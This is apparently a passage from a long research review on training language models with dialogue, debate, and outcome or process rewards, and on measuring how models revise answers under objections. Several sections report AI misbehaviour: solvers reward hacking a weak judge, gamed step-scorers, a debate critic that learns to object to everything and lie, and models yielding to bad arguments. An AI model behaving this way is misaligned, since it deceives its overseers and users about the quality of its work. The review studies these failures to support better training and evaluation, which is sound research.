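Even as a comparison of dialogue with monologue, the result has more than one explanation. The dialogues had several speakers, but their instructions also encouraged disagreement, which the monologue instructions did not. A single speaker can also make a mistake, notice it and go back. If monologues containing the same mistakes and corrections had done equally well, the benefit would come from self-correction rather than from having several speakers. Length could matter too. For Llama, Kim and colleagues merged the characters' turns into one block to keep the lengths comparable,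 but they do not describe doing this for Qwen. Llama's gap was at least as large as Qwen's, so separate blocks for each speaker do not seem to be essential.

Selecting only dialogues that ended with the right answer could also teach a model to yield to any objection. That habit does little harm on number puzzles, because anyone can check the sum, but it could be harmful on questions where the objection might be wrong.

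Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a different subject. They fine-tuned the small models on Countdown dialogues, this time written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models to classify 23,299 PolitiFact-rated claims as true, half true or false. Models fine-tuned on the dialogues improved faster early in this training than models with no fine-tuning.

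This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. The test had no monologue version, so fine-tuning on any worked solutions to Countdown might have helped as much. The dialogues helped the models learn the new task sooner, but the models practised on political claims throughout the reinforcement learning, so the result is not evidence that they could already do the task.

In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to move models of 32 billion parameters, about ten times as large, from monologue to dialogue. They wanted to fix a weakness that appears when a prompt contains several unrelated questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 74% on problems from a mathematics competition when it received them one at a time and 27% when it received them in batches of ten. On graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 66% to 46%. It sometimes answered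 only the first question, and sometimes kept jumping between questions without finishing any.

Shu and colleagues report that their dialogue models outperformed monologue models on the more complex batches. Assigning each question to its own character may help a model keep its work organised. This benefit has little to do with deliberation, because answering ten unrelated questions does not require anyone to hear an objection or change their mind.

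### Why correct human text can teach less

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, give a reason to doubt that human records work at least as well as invented ones. They fine-tuned small models on three kinds of worked solution: correct ones written by people, model-written ones that reached the right answer, and model-written ones that reached the wrong answer, which developers usually throw away.

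To collect the model-written solutions, the researchers had a stronger model, usually Gemma-2-27B, attempt each training problem 64 times. When a problem had both right and wrong attempts, they picked one of each at random. The table shows the best accuracy each model reached during training on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short Python programs (MBPP) and Countdown, which has no human solutions.

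| Model and test | Human, correct | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma 2B, MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2B, MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Gemma 2B, Countdown | none | 16% | 36% |

Two models learned much more school mathematics from solutions with wrong answers than from correct human solutions. The gaps of 11 and 20 points are far too large to be chance on a test of 1,319 questions. The competition results are less certain. That test has only 500 questions, so the difference between 17% and 19% is ten questions, although Chandra and colleagues report further statistical tests on this model that support their findings. Taking the best score from each run also favors runs whose accuracy fluctuates.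 Llama 8B's average accuracy on MATH over training was 17% with human solutions and 15% with wrong-answer solutions.

Qwen 1.5B gained nothing from model-written solutions on MATH, where it already scored 53% before fine-tuning, but it gained a lot on programming. Model-written text therefore seems to help most when the model has plenty left to learn.

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a wrong answer often comes at the end of mostly sound reasoning. In their example, a student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are nine ways to do this. One solution correctly splits the problem into three cases (both mathematics courses, algebra only, and geometry only) but counts 6 ways for each of the last two instead of 3, and gets 15. Another solution counts the first case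 three times and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which happens to be right. A developer who kept only solutions with correct answers would keep the second and throw away the first, which has the better method.

They also checked small samples by hand. Of ten Gemma solutions with correct answers, four had faulty reasoning, and of ten solutions with wrong answers, six had only minor problems. These samples are too small to establish how common such cases are, but they show that the final answer is a poor label for the quality of the reasoning.

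The other explanation is how close the training text is to the model's distribution, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to different texts. Text is close if the model was already fairly likely to write it. The model mainly has to learn the method when a solution is in a familiar style. If the style is unfamiliar, much of the loss comes from word choice, layout and skipped steps, so the model has to learn those too.

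The loss at the start of training gives a rough measure of this distance. For Gemma 2B on MATH, it was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on solutions with correct answers from the larger Gemma model. If these are averages per token, as is usual, the typical probability the model assigned to each actual token was about 42% (e^(−0.86)) in the human solutions and 57% (e^(−0.57)) in the model-written ones.

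Closeness can't be enough, though. Chandra and colleagues also had the larger model write deliberately absurd solutions. One calculates how many lemons a recipe needs by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. These solutions started with a loss of 0.59, almost the same as the good ones. When they made up a quarter of the training set, Gemma 2B scored 18% on MATH, down from 23% with none. At half, it scored 14%, and when all the solutions were absurd it scored 8%, below the 12% it scored before fine-tuning. The Countdown results also show that correctness matters a lot when the same model writes both sets of solutions.

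The human solutions in *Shape of Thought* were careful, correct and written by one person at a time. Chat transcripts are full of fragments, typing errors and half-finished thoughts, so they are probably even further from what a model would write. If a model in a future trial learned little from human discussions, the cause could be their style, and the arguments in them might still be useful.

### Rewriting human records

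If style is the obstacle, a developer could ask a model to rewrite the human text. Chandra and colleagues tried this with worked solutions, instructing the larger Gemma model to keep them correct and add no new details. Gemma 2B's best MATH score rose from 17% to 20%. Gemma 9B's rose from 30% to 37%, higher than the 34% it reached with correct-answer solutions that the larger model had written from scratch. On the programming test, rewriting added 5 to 18 points. Correct human solutions may therefore be useful for training once their wording is easier for the model to learn.

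The distribution argument may not explain all of this gain. On MATH, rewriting reduced the base model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, by only about 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. The rewritten solution that Chandra and colleagues print also shows slightly more of the working than the human original, and it adds the exact phrase that the prompt asks for to announce the final answer. Some of the improvement could come from clearer steps or from practice at the expected format.

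Discussions would be harder to rewrite than solutions, because the reasons people gave, and failed to give, are part of the data. Leopard, for example, announced a new answer without giving a reason. A model asked to tidy this up might write a message in which Leopard explains that a consonant behind the 6 would not break the rule. The message would be better, but it would credit Leopard with reasoning that is not in the record. Because Wason's puzzle is so famous, the model might also correct Narwhal's bad argument and so erase the failure from the record.

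The rewriting model should work on one message at a time, seeing the earlier messages but not the later ones or the correct answer. Someone who has not seen the original should then read the new version and note what each participant seems to believe after every message. If these notes do not match the participants' selections, the rewriting has changed the discussion. The developer should also recalculate the correction and loss rates, which should stay the same.

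### Training on reasons

A model can also learn from a summary of a discussion. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, used debates between models to produce reasons for answers to questions about images. Four models that could see the images answered each question, and whenever two disagreed, each defended its answer for two rounds. A judge model that could not see the image read the debate and each debater's description of the image. It listed the claims on both sides, scored them for qualities such as relevance and credibility, and chose an answer.

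Adhikari and Lapata fine-tuned two models on the judge's reasoning, without the back-and-forth of the debate. They used no correct answers in training and tested the models on sets of questions they had held out. For comparison, they did the same with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer and the judge asks it questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After consultancy | After debate |
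|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.2% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

These are averages over three sets of questions. Debate did better on all three for both models, even though consultancy produced about twice as many training examples. LLaVA-1.5 did not take part in the debates, so a model can benefit from other models' arguments.

One possible reason is that two opposing arguments gave the judge better material to reason from. But the judge was also right more often after debates, about 59–61% of the time depending on the debater, compared with 47–60% after consultancy, so the improvement might come from having more correct answers in the training set. Adhikari and Lapata did not train a version on the judge's answers without its reasons, which would have separated these explanations. Debate training worked even though roughly two in five verdicts were wrong,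 which fits the finding in *Shape of Thought* that reasoning towards a wrong answer can still be useful.

Adhikari and Lapata also saw models learn the wrong habit from their training data. One of the three sets had only yes-or-no questions and supplied far more training examples than the multiple-choice set they combined it with. Models trained on the mixture tended to treat multiple-choice questions as yes-or-no questions too, so Adhikari and Lapata dropped the yes-or-no examples when they tested on one of the multiple-choice sets.

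*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) also provides evidence about training on reasons, from experiments on the behaviour of older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test of its conduct improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated misconduct on a test built from fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from the task in the test. Training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

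This gives some reason to expect explanations to carry over to new situations better than a list of correct responses. It is only indirect evidence for deliberation, because the outcome measured was good conduct, not accurate belief, and because advice, principles and stories are not exchanges of objections. It also strengthens the case for testing models on subjects other than the one they were trained on, since a test resembling the training cases would have made direct training look successful.

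### An experiment with human transcripts

None of these experiments trains one model on human discussions and another on only the answers to the same problems. Such a comparison would need at least five versions of the same starting model, which experimenters call arms:

| Arm | What the model learns to write | What comparing it with the human transcript would test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The correct answer | Whether the discussion adds anything |
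| Monologue | One voice reasoning towards the answer | Whether an exchange adds anything to an explanation |
| Human transcript | The recorded messages, then the answer | |
| Shuffled transcript | The same messages in random order, then the answer | Whether it matters who replied to what |
| Model-written dialogue | An invented discussion, then the answer | Whether people contributed something a model would not |

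The shuffled arm takes little work to add and could be very informative. It keeps the words, speakers and length of the human transcript, but objections no longer follow the claims they respond to. If training on it worked equally well, the model would have been learning from vocabulary and format rather than from the structure of the argument.

The same model should write both the monologues and the invented dialogues, so that these two arms do not differ in authorship. The monologues should also include false starts and corrections, which would separate the effect of several speakers from the effect of fixing mistakes. Given the results of *Shape of Thought*, a sixth arm with rewritten human transcripts would be well worth adding. If it beat the arm with the original transcripts, the style of the originals would have been limiting the model's performance.

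All the arms should use the same problems and the same number of training tokens. Answers are much shorter than discussions, so the experimenters could top up the shorter arms with unrelated text, such as encyclopedia articles, until the totals match. During testing, a model that writes a discussion before answering does more computation than one that answers immediately, so the experimenters should let the answers-only model answer many times and submit its most common answer.

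The main comparison should use transcripts from groups that ended with the right answer, since the other arms also end with it. Selecting transcripts this way might teach the model to give in too easily, so the experimenters should also raise bad objections to each trained model's correct answers and record how many of those answers it abandons.

Existing collections do not have enough different problems for this. DeliData has one puzzle and DeliChess has three, while Kim and colleagues trained on 500 problems. Holding three discussions of each of 500 problems, with three people per discussion, would require 4,500 paid places. At DeliData's pay rates, that would cost $9,000 to $13,500, depending on how many people earn the bonus, not counting staff time and discarded chats. This seems modest compared with what developers spend on training data.

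The number of test questions depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose that the answers-only model gets 60% right and the experimenters want to detect a rise to 65%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and want an 80% chance of noticing a real improvement of that size. The standard formula for comparing two independent proportions gives the number of questions per arm:

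n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

The first number in the formula comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the second from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting an improvement half as large, 2.5 points, would require about four times as many questions. Comparing the human transcript with each of the four other arms creates four chances of a false alarm, and a simple correction for this raises the number of questions needed to detect the 5-point improvement to about 2,090.

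Giving every arm the same questions can reduce these numbers considerably, because experimenters can then compare two models using only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If this happens on 20% of the questions, about 630 questions in total are enough for a single comparison.

The experimenters also need to train each arm several times. If accuracy varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one run of each arm has a standard error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, however many questions they use. They could easily miss a true advantage of 5 points. With five runs per arm, the standard error from this variation falls to about 1.3 points.

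## Rewarding answers, reasoning steps or winning arguments

A developer using reinforcement learning can base the reward on a model's final answer (an outcome reward), its reasoning steps (a process reward) or a judge's verdict after a debate. The same piece of work can score well under one of these methods and badly under another.

Suppose a model must work out how long it takes to test every combination of settings on a control panel with two on/off switches, at five minutes per combination. The model reasons that each switch has two settings, that this makes 2 + 2 = 4 combinations, and that four tests at five minutes each take 20 minutes. The answer is right, but the second step is invalid because the model should have multiplied the settings instead of adding them. Both methods give 4 for two switches, but for three switches adding gives 6 combinations when the right number is 8.

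| Reward | What this solution earns | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | Adding as much as multiplying |
| Process reward (share of valid steps) | 2/3, or 1/3 if the scorer also rejects the step that relies on the bad one | Multiplying, if the scorer notices the error |
| Verdict after a debate | The share of the judge's votes that accept the answer, perhaps 5/8 | Whatever survives the opponent's objections |

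In group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. Every token in an attempt then becomes more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that five of eight attempts multiply and get the correct answer of 20 minutes, one adds and also gets 20, and two use invalid steps and get wrong answers. The average outcome reward is 0.75, so the attempt that adds is 0.25 above average, like the five that multiply. With a strict process reward, which gives 1 only if every step is valid, the average is 0.625. The attempt that adds gets 0, which is 0.625 below average.

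An outcome reward can still correct the habit if the training problems include panels with three or more switches, where adding fails. Varied training problems therefore give some protection against methods that work by luck.

The debate verdict is harder to predict. An opponent could correctly object that the settings multiply. The answer is still correct, so a judge told to assess only the answer should accept it. But a judge that can't solve the problem may take the objection as proof that the answer is wrong.

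### Scoring each step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that outcome feedback produced right final answers with few labels. Process feedback, or an approximation of it, reduced errors in the reasoning more.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, applied the idea to verifiers, which are models that estimate whether a solution is correct. They had people check each step of the training solutions, a method called process supervision. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that this improved performance by about 8% over training the verifier on final answers. In a smaller controlled comparison, where a large verifier supplied the labels instead of people, process supervision did better at every quantity of training data. Checking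 only final answers sometimes accepts flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and Lightman and colleagues caution that their competition problems may exaggerate this weakness.

Human labels for every step are expensive, so developers often train a model to do the scoring. This allows reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns reward by exploiting scoring errors instead of doing what the developer wanted. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on the scores of a learned step-scorer can exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. Process rewards therefore depend on the quality of the scorer, as debate rewards depend on the quality of the judge.

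It can also be unclear which step caused an error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that the first step that looks wrong may only reveal an earlier mistake. A model might misread "half of the remaining apples" as "half of all the apples", continue with sound arithmetic, and end up with a negative number of apples three lines later. A scorer that checks steps in order and marks down only the negative number would penalise a correct subtraction and reward the misreading.

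Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two rewards, and mixtures of them, in a model with only half a billion parameters. They trained it on school mathematics problems with reference solutions. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the reference calculations, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. They tested accuracy on 1,319 questions and looked more closely at the reasoning on 45 of them:

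| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answers | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answers | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding steps alone produced the most correct answers, 10 points more than rewarding answers alone. Partial credit probably helps a small model because it rarely solves a whole problem at first, and an outcome reward of zero gives it little to learn from. The process reward also used every intermediate result in the reference solution, while the outcome reward used only the last.

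Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that the process reward made reasoning more valid, but in their measurements it made reasoning less valid. The model trained on steps alone wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. Its scorer compared numbers, so it could not reliably detect bad logic. In the switch problem, it would probably have accepted "2 + 2 = 4" because 4 is the expected result. With 45 questions, the difference between 22% and 40% valid reasoning could be chance, but the difference between 22% and 60% is too large for that.

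Each figure also comes from a single training run. The 10-point gap in accuracy is about five times the standard error from the choice of test questions, but nobody knows how much the gap would vary between training runs. The odd result that a 10% weight on steps did worse than none might also change if the training were repeated.

Process supervision does not always give better results, either. In *KnowCoder-A1*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions by searching a structured database, mainly with rewards for right answers. It outperformed earlier systems trained to copy ideal sequences of steps. On kinds of questions absent from training, its score was up to 11.1% higher in relative terms than the best such system's, with a twelfth of the training data. Chen and colleagues argue that ideal sequences leave out failed searches, so a model that copies them never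 learns to recover, and that many questions have several good routes to the answer. The older systems imitated steps instead of earning rewards for them, so this is a weaker test of process rewards than it first appears. Still, the result is a reason for caution about scoring a discussion by comparing it with one approved line of argument.

### When judging answers teaches a model to check steps

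A developer may be able to train a model to check reasoning steps without labelling any steps for it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trained models as verifiers. The verifier reads a problem and someone else's solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step valid or invalid, and then states whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that last verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

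Fan and colleagues prove a condition under which this reward must nonetheless make the verifier's reasoning informative about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. D is whether the final answer is right, and Y is the list of which steps are valid. R is what the verifier has worked out from reading the solution alone, and Z is the reasoning it then writes. The left side is how much information Z adds to R about which steps are valid. P_e is the share of verdicts that are wrong, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of an event with that probability.

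If a verifier could not tell from R whether the answer was right, but its verdicts are usually correct, then its written reasoning must contain information about the outcome. The first two terms on the right give the minimum amount. Some of that information might have nothing to do with the steps, but no more than the last term, which is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after learning which steps were valid.

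Suppose that half of the solutions are right, that R gives no clue about which ones, and that the verifier's verdict is wrong 10% of the time. The first two terms come to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is right, the last term is zero, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If someone who knew which steps were valid could still predict the outcome with only 80% confidence, the last term is 0.72 and the bound falls to −0.19 bits. The verifier might still learn to check steps, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

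The switch problem is a small example where the condition fails. A verifier that spots the invalid addition and concludes that the answer is wrong gets no reward, while one that misses the error and approves the answer gets a reward of 1.

Mathematics mostly satisfies the condition, and the method worked well there. Fan and colleagues used 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong to train two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Scores out of 100 rose from 63.8 to 77.7 for one version and from 60.3 to 85.2 for the other. Two annotators checked 60 of the first version's results by hand and found that it had located the error correctly in 47 and explained it accurately in 38 of those.

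Training the same model to solve problems, with a reward for right answers, did not help it find errors. Its ProcessBench score fell slightly, to 62.8. Outcome rewards seem to teach error-finding when the model's task is to judge someone else's reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy alone made a model's reasoning more conversational, but a model can adopt the style of questioning itself without getting better at noticing mistakes.

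The gains were much smaller on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as using tools to answer a customer's request. Accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a weaker link between the outcome and the validity of individual steps, since an agent can fail by omitting a necessary action even when no step it took was clearly invalid. They also found that one older model learned a shortcut. It kept getting better at predicting whether answers were right, while its step-checking peaked early and then declined.

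Open questions and risk judgements often violate the condition more severely. Suppose careful reasoning gives an event a probability of 70%, and that 70% is exactly right. Someone who knew that every step was valid would still have 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the event will happen. If all the questions were like this, no verifier could predict the outcomes with an error rate below 30%, so the first two terms would come to at most 0.12 bits and the bound would be far below zero. Even good reasoning would give the wrong answer 30% of the time, and bad reasoning would often succeed by luck. Averaging over many events reduces the effect of luck, so developers can still train forecasters on outcomes.

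More data would not remove the other difficulties. A risk assessment can go wrong because nobody considered one way an accident could start, much as an agent can fail by leaving out an action. Experts may also disagree about whether a reasoning step is valid, such as estimating a new technology's danger from an older one's record. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no outcome to predict.

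### Why an opponent might make honesty pay

Debate training doesn't need an answer key, which makes it attractive for these questions. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people or weaker models to supervise stronger models. A judge that can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

Suppose a judge working alone accepts 80% of right answers and 70% of plausible wrong ones. Being right raises a model's chance of acceptance by only 10 points, so the model has little incentive to work on accuracy rather than presentation. If an opponent's objections reduce acceptance to 75% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones, being right raises the chance by 40 points. The objections strengthen the incentive to be honest only if they lower acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones, and they weaken it if they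 do the opposite.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a similar condition in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using experiments on programming and abstract puzzles. Debate reliably helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The kind of judge may matter too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate improved the accuracy of human judges but had mixed effects on weaker models.

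Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter model defended the right answer, and another defended the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge, a stronger model that saw only the speeches and the quotations in them, gave a probability for each answer.

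To train the debater, the researchers first fine-tuned it on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then had it debate itself. For one side, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed it, calculated without using the correct answer. Training made the model favour the speech with the higher reward.

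The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only been fine-tuned, a small but statistically significant gain. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, which each argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training made the consultants more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

Differences in how the debaters and consultants argued suggest why. By the end of training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. Success with the training judge also predicted success with a different judge much better for debaters than for consultants, so the debaters had probably learned more generally useful arguments.

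There is little evidence that debate helped judges because the debaters answered each other's objections. Averaged over training, judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant, 77% with a debate, and 75% when they read speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides, and at most a small part came from the exchange between them. Debates with one speech per side, where neither side could reply, were also as useful to the judge as debates with two.

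Arnesen and colleagues did not directly test whether debate training teaches a model to deliberate, because they measured the judge's accuracy instead of the model's. They also assigned sides, so the model spent half its time learning to defend wrong answers. It is also unclear what the human transcripts contributed, since every debater had trained on them.

### Debate training and reward hacking

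Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answer. The same model acted as a solver, which wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and as a critic, which argued against each solution in a short reply. A weaker judge, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, and another with the true answers.

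Without a critic, the solver began reward hacking. The judge's approval kept rising, but the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. A solver trained on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge alone ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6)).

The difference in peak accuracy is small and comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same question as independent. They are probably right that the stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall. A method that requires stopping at the right moment is therefore of little use on the questions where a judge is most needed.

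Two other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions to choose between sped up reward hacking. Asking the solver for short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, produced a lower peak and a steeper decline. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and restricting it to brief answers, adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more.

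Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of helping it reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50–150 words to keep the critic from dominating, but the limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and others, who trained a different model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver's accuracy rose even as exploitation of the judge got worse, so a rise in accuracy is not enough to show that the arguments were sound.

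The critic's behaviour is the most relevant part for learning to deliberate. In most runs, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it got more reward when the judge rejected the solution. It ended up behaving like critics instructed to attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They plan to deploy only the solver's first answer, so they don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver becomes more accurate.

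That is reasonable if the goal is a better solver. But a model that has learned to object to everything would be a poor discussion partner, and one that never concedes can't track the truth. Rewarding the critic for honest persuasion is possible but difficult. When Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for its own verdict, so it could evidently recognise many errors that it struggled to explain to the judge.

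### Choosing a reward for the question

Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback when success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise. Later evidence supports a similar rule, with more caution about who or what scores the process.

An outcome reward is the sensible default for checkable questions, such as mathematics or programs with thorough tests. The problems should vary enough that a method that works by luck soon fails. A small model that rarely finds a right answer may also need credit for individual steps. To train a model to find flaws in other people's reasoning, the developer should reward it for correctly judging their solutions, as Fan and colleagues did.

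Most questions in policy analysis are partly checkable. Nobody can say for certain whether a flood barrier is worth building, but anyone can check the arithmetic in the case for it and whether its sources contain the figures it cites. A developer can reward those steps and add an outcome reward for any prediction that later resolves. Where possible, having a program check a step is safer than having a model judge it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this distinction, and notes that learned step-scorers can be gamed, which is the problem that checking answers by program was meant to remove. However, the steps that no program can check are often the important ones, and a model may learn to do correct arithmetic on bad assumptions.

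Debate training is the most promising of the three for uncheckable questions, such as the chance that a new technology causes a catastrophe, because it needs neither an answer key nor agreed labels for each step. However, it has not been tested on such questions. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics so they could measure accuracy, and they expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective questions. A developer who tries debate training anyway should include some questions with known answers and track the judge's accuracy on them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suggest keeping a more powerful judge out of training and using its scores in place of the missing answers. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the other judge's do not, the developer should stop training.

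## Testing whether a model changes its mind for good reasons

A model that has trained on discussions or been rewarded for arguing may still respond badly to objections, so developers need to test how it revises its answers. The tester records the model's answer and stated confidence before and after presenting an argument against that answer. For comparison, the tester should repeat some questions without an argument, because models often change their answers when they are simply asked again. The tester can also say only "I think you're wrong", which applies pressure without giving a reason.

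Final accuracy is a poor summary of the results. Suppose that two models answer 100 hard questions with two possible answers each, and the tester argues against every first answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 18 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Right answers lost | 2 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Right at the end | 56 | 56 |
| Correction rate | 0.30 | 0.80 |
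| Loss rate | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Under pressure, Model B abandons 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, and its score improves only because most of them were wrong. On easier questions, where both models start with 80 right answers, the same rates would raise Model A to 82 and lower Model B to 32.

Measuring both rates takes a lot of questions. Distinguishing a loss rate of 5% from one of 15% requires about 140 initially right answers from each model, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The correction rate needs a similar number of initially wrong answers, and a model that is right 90% of the time would have to answer about 1,400 questions to produce that many. Using questions that the model gets right about half the time therefore keeps the total number needed lowest.

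### Good arguments for false conclusions

Correction and loss rates also depend on which arguments the tester chooses. If every argument for a true conclusion is good and every argument for a false one is bad, a model could do well by recognising the right answer without judging the arguments. The tester should therefore include good and bad arguments for both true and false conclusions.

Unlike a sound deductive argument, a good argument from evidence can have a false conclusion, because evidence can mislead by chance. Suppose a bag holds ten balls, either seven red and three blue or three red and seven blue, with both equally likely. Someone draws a ball at random five times, putting it back each time, and gets four reds. The odds that most of the balls are red rise to (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%. Now suppose someone instead searches through the bag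 and picks out three red balls to argue that most are red. This is a bad argument, because both kinds of bag contain at least three red balls, so the probability should stay at 50%.

| Argument that most balls are red | If most are red | If most are blue |
|---|---|---|
| Four reds in five random draws | Should move to 93% | Should also move to 93% |
| A search that found three reds | Should stay at 50% | Should stay at 50% |

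A mostly blue bag produces four reds in five draws about 3% of the time. A model that sees those draws and gives a 93% chance that the bag is mostly red has reasoned correctly but reached the wrong conclusion, and a tester who looked only at the final answer would count this as a failure. This is common in risk assessment, where the best available evidence can be misleading.

The tester should report each combination separately, because the overall rates can hide good judgement. Suppose half the arguments on each side are good. A model that accepts 90% of the good arguments and 10% of the bad ones will have a correction rate and a loss rate of 50%, the same as a model that decides by tossing a coin. The good and bad arguments should also match in length and tone, so that the model can't tell them apart by style.

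### Impossible statistics and withdrawn reasons

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, varied the quality of an argument while keeping its conclusion the same. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as a company's customer retention rate. In the most revealing trials, one source disagreed with the other three. It gave its estimate alone, with a sensible method and plausible statistics, or with the same method and statistics that could not be genuine.

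In the customer example, the fake statistic was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. For a retention rate of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide (2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400)). Pradhan and Goley measured how far the dissenting source pulled each model's estimate:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the others)

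In one trial, the others averaged about 82% and the dissenter claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but then settled on 52–55%, a reliance of 0.82 to 0.91, where 1 would mean fully adopting the dissenter's estimate. Across all trials with a lone dissenter, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance averaged 0.68 when the statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. GPT-5.4 did a little better, with 0.58 and 0.48. Impossible statistics added roughly 74% as much influence as valid ones.

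The models could often find the flaw when that was their only task. When given only the customer claim and asked to review its statistics, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They did much worse on a marketing example, where the best model found the flaw in only 23% of reviews, so they may have lacked the knowledge to find it. Still, a test that only asked models to find errors would greatly overestimate how well they use that ability when several sources disagree.

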